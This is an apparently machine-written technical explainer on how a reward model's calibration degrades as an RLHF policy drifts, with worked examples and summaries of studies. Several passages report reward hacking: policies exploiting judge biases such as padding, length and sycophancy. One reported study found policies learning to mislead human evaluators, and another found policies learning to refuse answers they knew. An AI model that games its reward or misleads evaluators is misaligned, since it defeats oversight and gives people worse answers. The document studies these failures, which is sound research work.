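# Keeping reward model confidence valid as the policy moves away from the calibration data

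## Reward models, calibrated confidence and why training moves the policy

A reward model is a model trained to score responses to prompts. Developers use one in place of a human judge because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people could supply. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

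A developer will often want to know whether a response with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being good. The usual check uses a calibration set, which consists of labelled responses kept out of the reward model's training. The model or mix of models that wrote those responses is called the source policy. Training then changes the model, so the current policy writes different responses, and the check may not hold for them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, identifies this policy drift as something that can leave scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit.

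### From comparisons to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on human demonstrations. Next, they collect human comparisons between answers, because qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to capture in a single ideal answer, and people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write one.

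Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a sentence about checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which is correct but also much longer, and the record does not show how much the length affected the choice.

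The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

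The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. A raw score of 3.1 therefore has no meaning by itself. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, stress that such scores are comparable only within one prompt. Converting a score into the probability that a response is good requires a function fitted on labelled responses.

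Agnihotri and Kapoor fit a calibration map for an LLM judge, a language model that grades responses and so serves as a reward model. The map is a logistic curve with two parameters, which they fit to 1,024 labelled answers to maths problems and then freeze. The answers came from models other than the one they later trained, so the source policy and the current policy differed from the first step. LLM judges are now common as rewards in large-scale training. Agnihotri and Kapoor list DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 among the systems that use them, and note that the developers of these three systems do not report whether their judges' scores are calibrated.

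### Calibration, ranking and coverage

In the simplest case, each response is labeled either good or bad. A reward model is calibrated if, among the responses with score p, a fraction p is good. This is a property of the group, and it does not mean that each response in the group has probability p of being good. Most of the problems described below come from this difference.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from calibration. Responses are sorted into bins by score, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's average score and its observed frequency of good responses, with each bin weighted by its share of the responses. A bin with 1% of the responses and a gap of 50 percentage points therefore adds only half a percentage point to the ECE.

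ECE's second weakness is that it can be zero for a model that is useless as a reward, such as one that scores every response 0.6 when 60% of all responses are good. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore report ECE but base their comparisons on measures such as the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier noted that forecasters could not game this score, because stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

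The Brier score also splits into two parts, as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) shows for a model with a finite number of possible outputs. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated probability and q, the frequency of good responses in the group given that probability. The refinement part is the average of q(1 − q) over these groups, which is small when each group is nearly all good or nearly all bad. The constant 0.6 has a calibration part of 0 and a refinement part of 0.24.

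Ranking quality is separate from calibration and is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random good response scores higher than a random bad one. Halving every score ruins the calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged. Some uses of a reward model need only the ranking. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for best-of-N selection, in which a developer samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The outcome depends only on how the scores rank the responses, so a reward model can select well even if its probabilities are badly calibrated.

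Coverage applies to sets or intervals rather than single probabilities. A method has coverage 1 − α if its set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. For a label on a ten-point scale, a method with a 90% target might output the interval from 5 to 9. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) distinguishes marginal coverage, which holds on average over the data, from conditional coverage, which must hold for each input. For example, if three quarters of prompts are easy and their intervals always contain the label, 60% coverage on the hard quarter still gives 90% overall.

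Perfect probabilities yield coverage. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives the standard recipe: add labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the target coverage, 1 − α. If a response has an 80% chance of being good and the target is 90%, the set is {good, bad}. That set is certain to contain the true label but gives no information about the response, whereas the probability of 0.8 does. Conversely, a set with valid coverage does not give the probability of any particular label inside it.

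Calibration, AUROC and marginal coverage are all measured as averages over some distribution of responses, so their values can change when that distribution changes, even if the reward model stays the same.

### What the optimiser does to the policy

Training against the reward model alone tends to go wrong, because the policy finds responses whose high scores come from the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference policy π₀, usually the fine-tuned model from which training starts. For a prompt x and responses y from the policy π, the objective is to maximise

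E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β controls how strongly training penalizes it.

GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage as (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update uses this advantage to raise or lower the response's probability. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses groups of eight and β = 0.04. Agnihotri and Kapoor set β = 0.001 and don't divide by the standard deviation, so that a calibrated reward keeps its scale in the update.

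The objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in a few lines. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

Σ π(y) · [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the first logarithm:

Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution; it only fails to sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

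π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise then equals KL(π ‖ π⋆) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so π⋆ is the unique optimum. (Some papers write β for the inverse of the β used here, which makes the exponent βr.) *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

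If the source policy is also the reference, the formula gives the policy drift directly. The probability of each response under the optimal policy, divided by its probability under the source policy, is exp(r/β)/Z. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). At β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148.

The score is the true reward plus an error, so the factor exp(score/β) equals exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β). The optimiser cannot separate these two factors. Training moves the policy toward responses the reward model scores higher, and an overestimate of 0.5 has the same effect as a real improvement of 0.5.

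*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy model in which a judge's error looks small before training, but optimizing against the judge makes bad outputs common. The base model produces a bad output with a small probability ε. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, but the judge scores them 0 and γ. On samples from the base model, the judge's mean squared error is only ε(1 + γ)². With ε = 1% and γ = 1, the error is 0.04, which few people would worry about. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad output by e⁵, which raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 60%.

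Real training departs from the formula. Liu and colleagues describe PPO, long the dominant algorithm, as solving the objective only approximately, and short runs stop well before any optimum. With a penalty as weak as β = 0.001, the number of training steps probably limits the drift more than the penalty does. The source policy may also differ from the reference. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that preference data usually come from a mixture of policies, and that the prompts may differ between labelling and evaluation. The formula then still gives the optimum's drift from the reference, but it leaves out the distance between the source policy and the reference.

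### Plain and padded answers

Suppose the responses that a reward model scores at about 0.8 are either plain answers, 90% of which are good, or answers padded with filler, only 30% of which are good. In this score bin, the source policy writes five plain answers for every padded one, so the share of good responses is (5 × 90% + 1 × 30%)/6 = 80%, and the bin is perfectly calibrated.

Training then makes padding more common, until the bin holds equal numbers of padded and plain answers. Now (90% + 30%)/2 = 60% of the answers scored 0.8 are good, even though the reward model has not changed and each kind of answer is as good as before.

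In this example, if plain and padded answers to the same prompt have exactly the same score, the exponential formula multiplies both by the same factor. The mix then stays at five to one, so something else must cause it to change. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) prove in *Steered Not Stirred* that, in general, reweighting by a function of the score leaves the distribution of responses at each exact score unchanged.

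The difference in score can come from the width of the bin. In a bin that runs from 0.75 to 0.85, plain answers might score 0.792 and padded answers 0.84. If there are five plain answers for every padded one, the average score is 0.80. At β = 0.03, the gap of 0.048 multiplies the odds of padding by e^1.6, or about five, which makes the split roughly even.

Pooling different prompts has the same effect, and narrower bins do not cure it. Say that two prompts come up equally often:

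| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Responses scored exactly 0.8 | plain, 90% good | padded, 30% good |
| All other responses | scored 0.9 | scored 0.5 |
| Share scored 0.8 under the source policy | 50% | 10% |
| Share scored 0.8 at the optimum, β = 0.1 | 27% | 69% |

Before training, plain responses outnumber padded ones five to one among those scored 0.8, and 80% of the responses with that score are good. On the first prompt, training moves probability from responses scored 0.8 towards those scored 0.9. On the second, 0.8 is the highest available score, so training moves probability towards responses with that score. After training, 72% of all responses scored 0.8 are padded, and only 47% are good. This example assumes exact optimisation with the source policy as the reference, which keeps the mix of plain and padded responses fixed at each exact score on each prompt. If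 either condition fails, that mix can shift too.

Length is a documented weakness of real reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports earlier findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on pairs in which one response had deliberately been given a trait such as vagueness or jargon. The mismatch exceeded 50% for each of those two traits and was substantial for length and sycophancy. LLM judges picked the sycophantic response roughly 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

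The direction of the error varies between reward models, though. When *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the length of answers to school maths questions, an older reward model scored the verbose ones higher, while some state-of-the-art models overcorrected and scored them lower. Subtracting a fixed penalty for length could therefore make a newer model worse.

### When calibration survives

Calibration survives every possible change of policy if and only if each response's score equals its true probability of being good. When this holds, every response scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being good, so changing how often the policy writes each response doesn't affect calibration. If even one response has a score that differs from its true probability, the scores are miscalibrated for a policy that writes only that response.

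The bin of plain and padded answers met a much weaker condition, because its confidence was right only on average. The difference is called the grouping loss, which *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) places within the refinement part of a proper score. In the example, the bin's Brier score starts at 0.16, of which 0.05 is grouping loss from treating plain and padded answers alike. The other 0.11 is uncertainty that would remain even if the kind of answer were known. ECE at this stage is zero. Once the mix is even, the Brier score is 0.28 and the calibration gap is 20 percentage points. The initial grouping loss was a sign of this risk, but ECE on the calibration set cannot detect it.

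More labels from the source policy would not necessarily help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that a reward model generally cannot represent human judgement exactly. Training then finds the best approximation on the source policy's responses, which is generally not the best one on the current policy's, even with unlimited data. They interpret overoptimization, in which scores keep rising while quality as people judge it stalls or falls, as a consequence of this mismatch.

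Multicalibration demands more than calibration on average but less than exactness everywhere, requiring calibration to hold across a class of subgroups or reweightings at once. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), its guarantees carry over to a new distribution when functions in that class can closely approximate the density ratio, which is the probability of an input under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old. If a developer had calibrated the scores separately for plain and padded answers, they would have become 0.9 and 0.3 and stayed calibrated for every mix of the two. But this requires someone to think of padding in advance, and training may well push the policy toward a flaw that nobody listed.

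All of these examples are cases of covariate shift, in which the prompts and responses change but the probability of each label given a prompt and a response does not. A different problem arises when that probability changes. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, as Liu and colleagues emphasise, so a new pool of annotators, or new instructions to the old one, can change the label given to the same response. Suppose new instructions ask for brevity and only 10% of padded answers now count as good. The original bin, still with five other answers for every padded one, then drops from 80% good to about 77% without any policy drift.

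Old labels are still usable under covariate shift, because each label remains correct for its response and only the proportions of responses are wrong. In principle, one can correct the proportions by reweighting the old examples. Ackermann and colleagues write out the weight for a pair of responses and show that the probability of the human's choice appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels, leaving only the two policies' probabilities. If the annotators' standard has changed, the probability of the human's choice no longer cancels, and correcting for the change requires labels collected under the new standard.

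## Measurements of reward model calibration during policy training

Few researchers have directly measured how much calibration a reward model loses during policy training. Many more have measured ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. Others have measured whether the trained policy's confidence in its own answers matches how often it is right.

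In papers, "calibration in RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually refers to the policy's confidence, which can be miscalibrated even when the reward is exact. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), policies earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward has no calibration error, yet the policies become severely overconfident. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines how a reward for sycophancy distorts the probability that a language model gives to the option it selects. Training can also improve a policy's calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), it cut an agent's expected calibration error (ECE) on simulated household tasks from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. A policy's calibration does not show whether the reward model's scores are calibrated.

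### Early checks against human preferences

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked calibration on held-out comparisons from a fixed dataset. Crowdworkers had talked with a language model and chosen between two replies at each turn. The researchers grouped these pairs by the gap between the reward model's scores for the two replies, and compared how often the model agreed with the crowdworker to the rate the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for that gap. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the prediction closely, and those trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Bai and colleagues concluded that they could trust the probabilities implied by the scores during reinforcement learning, as long as the scores stayed in the range they had tested.

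Policy training pushes scores towards the top of that range and beyond. To study the effect without buying more labels, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's responses. The two scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the second reward model giving lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust to this optimisation. The test can miss errors because two reward models trained on similar data may overrate the same responses.

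The same researchers also had crowdworkers choose between outputs from snapshots of the policy taken at different points in training, and compared those choices with win rates predicted from the reward model's scores. The predictions substantially overestimated how much the crowdworkers would prefer the later snapshots.

Much of this discrepancy came from the conversations rather than the replies. During training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworker tests, each snapshot wrote every reply in the conversation. Scoring the conversations from these tests removed a large part of the overestimate. The rest remained even when the researchers ignored the size of the scores and counted only which reply the reward model preferred, so some of its preferences were also wrong. Because these win rates are averaged over each snapshot,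 they show that the reward model was overconfident but not which scores were too high.

Bai and colleagues' final reward model also ranked pairs less accurately as the responses improved. It agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from the initial models, 70% of pairs from models that used best-of-N selection and 67% of pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. They had trained this reward model on all three kinds of data, and they attribute the decline to better responses being harder to tell apart. Such a decline can occur without miscalibration. If two responses are almost equally good, a calibrated reward model might give one a 55% chance of being preferred, and it would be right on 55% of such pairs.

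### Gold rewards and growing drift

Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

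The proxies' scores kept rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold reward rose at first, then peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted it with the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1).

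Gao and colleagues had already calibrated the proxies in these plots by rescaling each one's scores so that its predicted probabilities best fitted the gold model's on a validation set. This put the scores on a sensible scale for the initial responses, but the gap between proxy and gold scores still widened as the policy moved. The gap is a difference between average scores, so it does not give the calibration error at any particular score.

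The fall in gold reward rules out one fairly harmless kind of error, in which the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. With such errors, the average gold reward would rise linearly with the proxy's score. Optimising the proxy would raise the gold reward by less than it raised the score, but would never make the gold reward fall. The proxies' errors must therefore have had some other structure that the policies could exploit.

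In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not change the policy's gold reward at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop earlier, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore cannot use their curves to work out how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data.

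### Unfamiliar responses and on-policy accuracy

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured ECE itself in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, though without training a policy. They took a small reward model for English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Its ECE was already poor on the original English text, at 14.5%. Translating only the prompts lowered it to 10.8%, and translating only the responses raised it to 20.0%. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% with translated prompts and to 65.7% with translated responses.

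They also replaced, inserted or deleted random words to control the size of the shift. Small changes made accuracy fall faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent, but a low ECE isn't very useful if the reward model can no longer tell the responses apart. Policies usually learn to write fluent text that differs moderately from the calibration responses, so their shift is probably closer to the case with small changes.

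The small effect of unfamiliar prompts may not carry over to reward models that judge one response at a time. In a comparison, one of the two responses is always preferred, however hard the prompt is. When a reward model judges single responses, harder prompts lower the share of good responses, and that alone can make the model miscalibrated.

Later work tested ranking accuracy on the policy's own responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs. Some pairs came from the policy they were about to train, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. A stronger reward model labeled all the pairs.

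The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's pairs ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. Choosing between them by accuracy on UltraFeedback would therefore select the model that is less accurate on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses and low accuracy on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns higher scores without doing the task better. They took these measurements before training began, so they did not measure how accuracy changes as the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with corrected weights, which is one way to follow that change.

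Razin and colleagues also moved the true rewards closer together without changing their order. The resulting reward ranked every pair correctly, but it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did.

### Two frozen judges over 100 training steps

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the calibration of two judges on the policy's own answers throughout training. Both judges use the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and both estimate the probability that a maths answer is correct without seeing the reference solution. One, the softmax judge, takes this probability from the model's ordinary next-token output. The other, the decision model, has an additional output layer, which the company FuturixAI trained to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities.

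Four older models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku) wrote the 1,024 maths answers used to calibrate both judges. Each judge, with its calibration frozen, then supplied the only reward in its own GRPO run. At each of 100 steps, the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 answers per run. A program checked every answer against the reference solution, but the results did not affect training.

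| | Decision model | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on the fitting data | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| ECE on the policy's answers | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score on the policy's answers | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC on the policy's answers | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average score minus share correct | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

Both judges were less well calibrated on the policy's answers than on the fitting data. The softmax judge's ECE more than doubled, while the decision model's rose by about half. The figures for the fitting data are only a rough baseline, because fitting and testing on the same answers makes the ECE look too low, while a small sample makes it look too high. With 1,024 answers spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated judge an ECE of around 0.03, but with 25,600 answers it would add very little.

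The last row of the table gives the gap between reward and truth. The size of this gap cannot exceed the ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap but not in the ECE. Here it is roughly two thirds of the decision model's ECE and more than three quarters of the softmax judge's. Most of the error therefore came from both judges generally scoring answers too low.

The gap stayed within these narrow bands for all 100 steps. The error was present almost from the start, when the judges were first used on a new model and new problems, and further training did not noticeably increase it. Agnihotri and Kapoor conclude that the decision model stays calibrated as the policy drifts. The result supports this for the average score, but the ECE was computed over all the steps together. If training had made high scores too high and low scores too low, the gap could have stayed flat while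 calibration got worse. An ECE for each stage of the run would show whether calibration changed during training.

The policy also drifted only modestly. The run covered at most 3,200 of the 5,584 training problems. With the decision model as its reward, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a standard test set, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and its average answer grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. Training on the reference solutions lengthened answers by almost the same amount, so the policy probably wasn't writing longer answers to exploit the judge.

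Each judge had one run, with a single random seed, a single policy and only maths problems. The policy was far smaller than the judges, which may have made its errors easier to spot. Both researchers work at FuturixAI, which built the decision model, but the model is public, so others can repeat the measurement.

### How much miscalibration affects training

Halving the ECE made no clear difference to the trained policy. The policy trained with the decision model scored 1.3 points higher on MATH500 than the one trained with the softmax judge (95% interval −0.5 to +3.1). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so an underestimate shared equally by all eight answers cancels out. How the judge separates the answers within a group matters most. When only one of the eight answers was correct, the decision model scored it highest 59.3% of the time and the softmax judge 52.3%. In 57% of the groups,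 the answers were all correct or all wrong, and these groups gave the policy almost no useful signal with either judge.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes two reward models that scored coding agents' attempts to fix software bugs. In best-of-N selection they performed similarly, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When they were used as rewards for reinforcement learning, one produced steady improvement and the other led training to collapse. The one that led to collapse had an ECE about three times as high.

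The reward model with worse calibration also had a lower AUROC, by 0.095, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of poor calibration from that of poor ranking. Shum and colleagues measured calibration and AUROC on attempts by a fixed model, Qwen3-Coder-Max, before using the reward models to train a different model. They did not track calibration during training.

The pattern of a judge's errors can matter as much as their average size. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when a judge systematically rejects one kind of correct answer, the policy learns to refuse instead of giving such answers, even when it has the relevant knowledge. ECE does not distinguish these systematic errors from random ones.

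### Hard problems and the share of correct answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained Qwen3-1.7B for 50 steps on 1,758 hard problems, which it had solved in at most three of eight attempts before training. They used the decision model with the same frozen calibration. Its average probability that an answer was correct was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. (The reward in this run also gave partial credit for correct steps, so the average reward was higher than 0.28.)

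The ECE was 0.11, equal to the difference between 0.28 and 0.17. Nearly all of the error was therefore overconfidence, whereas on the full set of problems the same judge had been underconfident. It still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it gave only 65% of the correct answers a probability above 0.5.

Differences in the share of correct answers could explain both errors. A judge calibrated on a set where 36% of answers are correct, as here, will tend to score answers too low where more are correct and too high where fewer are. The share was 17% on the hard problems and probably well above 36% on the full training set, since Qwen3-1.7B already solved 72% of MATH500 before training.

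Bayes' rule gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose the judge's scores for correct answers have the same distribution as in the calibration set, and so do its scores for wrong answers. When the share of correct answers falls from 36% to 17%, the odds that an answer is correct shrink by a factor of 2.7. An answer with a score of 0.5 then has a 27% chance of being correct. If the share rises to 72% instead, the same score means an 82% chance. The assumption will not hold exactly, but the calculation predicts the direction of the error in both runs.

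Shum and colleagues' experiments with training data fit this explanation. They kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts. With two successes for every failure, their reward model had an ECE of 0.080 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which succeeds about half the time. With one success for every eight failures, the ECE was 0.349. AUROC changed far less, from 0.805 to 0.778.

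Training a reward model on the policy's own attempts did not reliably improve its calibration. On Qwen3-Coder-Max, a reward model trained on Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts had an ECE of 0.067, compared with 0.145 for one trained on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the reward model trained on Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts had the higher ECE, at 0.148 compared with 0.113 for one trained on Claude's.

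### Refitting on 100 labels

Changing the subject of the questions can hurt calibration as much as changing the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the calibration fitted on maths to answers in four other domains, without training any policy. The decision model's ECE was 0.074 on general knowledge questions, 0.075 on instruction following, 0.088 on graduate-level science and 0.142 on code, all lower than without calibration. The maths calibration raised the softmax judge's ECE in all four domains, from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following.

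They then refitted the decision model's two parameters on 100 labelled answers from the new domain. On code, ECE fell from 0.142 to 0.090 and improved in 19 of 20 random splits of the data. On graduate-level science, it fell from 0.088 to 0.075. They also propose refitting for hard maths problems but have not tested it there, and they have not tried it during a training run.

A refit adjusts the scores without giving the judge new information. Before calibration, only 74% of the code answers that the decision model scored above 0.9 were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge that reads code without running it can't detect some bugs. Refitting can lower the scores of all these answers closer to their actual accuracy, but it can't identify the incorrect ones.

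One hundred labels are enough to detect only large errors. If 17% of answers are correct, the share of correct answers in a random sample of 100 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The 11-point overestimate on the hard problems would usually be detectable, but the decision model's underestimate of 4 to 6 points on the full set would be hard to tell from chance.

### Longer runs and open-ended tasks

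According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, nobody before them had measured whether a reward stays calibrated on the policy's changing samples during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues came close by comparing predicted and actual win rates, but they used averages. No one appears to have published an ECE for a reward model over a long run or on an open-ended task, although some researchers have measured interval coverage during training. Most of the evidence for these settings shows that scores and quality diverge.

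*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports both reward model scores and actual success rates on tasks where a program can check success. Its process reward model scores each step of an attempt by predicting the final outcome. During policy training, the average score kept rising while the actual success rate peaked and then fell, so the predictions must have become more optimistic relative to the results. The paper also tests whether disagreement among several reward models trained on different parts of the data would expose the problem, but all of their scores rose together.

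Process reward models estimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed, which, unlike the correctness of a final answer, depends on which model finishes it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) therefore checks calibration separately for each language model, by having that model complete each partial solution eight times and counting the successes. Policy training thus causes more than covariate shift. As the policy improves, the correct score for the same partial solution changes, and labels from an earlier policy can become wrong.

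When a task has no checkable answer, researchers usually use a stronger judge's scores in place of ground truth. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows policies for more than 1,000 steps and scores them with the larger model gpt-oss-120b. All the policies eventually received almost the maximum reward from their training judges. Those trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking. Those trained with reasoning judges also improved according to gpt-oss-120b, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster, a change that a 100-step run would have missed.

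Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies for about 460 steps to write stories, which they rated with a gold judge trained on Reddit votes. On a fixed set of human stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies reached a higher peak gold rating when the judges used as rewards answered directly.

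In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs with a reasoning judge, the gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and ended at 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap implies that the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time under the gold judge. They could not recover reliable figures for how often the two judges agreed on individual stories during training, so the cause of the decline is unclear. The gold judge may also have become less reliable as the stories changed. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best point began with the same line, while the gold judge was trained on human stories that presumably varied far more.

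*EvoRS* (2026) argues that developers must test rewards on the responses that appear during optimisation as well as on fixed examples. But researchers tend to measure things other than calibration. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judges by how often they give tied scores, how accurate and consistent they are, and how a stronger grader rates the trained policy. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) acknowledges that its judge has not yet been compared with people or with other judges.

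Asking people to label the new responses would not fully solve this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators judged a policy's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. Depending on the task and the reward, 71% to 90% of them made more errors on the later answers, even though they put in at least as much effort. A reward model could therefore match the human labels perfectly and still overestimate how many answers are correct.

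## Split conformal prediction and what it guarantees for reward scores

Split conformal prediction uses a calibration set to put an interval around each new reward score, and it guarantees a minimum probability that the interval contains the label. A low calibration error on past responses gives no such guarantee about the next one. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the reward model is, as long as the new response comes from the same distribution as the calibration responses, which stops being true as training changes the policy.

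### The algorithm and its proof

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a version of the method that works with any predictive model. Suppose a reward model predicts the rating that a person would give a response on a ten-point scale. The developer then takes four steps:

1. Hold out n rated responses that played no part in training the reward model.
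2. Compute a nonconformity score for each one. This number is larger when the rating fits the prediction worse, and the simplest choice is the absolute error, |rating − prediction|.
3. Sort the n errors and let q be the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. Give each new response the interval from its prediction − q to its prediction + q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 90, so q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 points, a response with a predicted rating of 7.1 gets the interval from 5.9 to 8.3, which contains the ratings 6, 7 and 8.

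The proof uses only the rank of the new response's error when it and the 99 old errors are sorted from smallest to largest. If the 100 responses are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the new rating exactly when the new error is at most q, the 90th smallest of the old errors. This happens exactly when the new error has rank 90 or lower, so the interval contains the new rating with probability 90/100.

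For other values of n and α, the same argument gives a coverage of ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). The argument assumes that no two errors are equal, but ties can only raise the coverage. With eight labels and a 90% target, the formula gives the ninth smallest of eight errors, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to include every possible rating. A 90% target needs at least nine labels, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

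The proof does not depend on the reward model's accuracy. A poor reward model makes large errors, which lead to a large q and wide intervals.

A developer can break exchangeability before the policy changes. A reward model's errors tend to be similar on answers that GRPO samples for the same prompt. If a calibration set consists of eight answers to each of twelve prompts, an answer to a new prompt is not exchangeable with them. Using one answer per prompt avoids this problem. The guarantee also fails if the developer uses the calibration set to choose between two reward models, because the chosen model's errors on that set are probably smaller than its errors on new responses.

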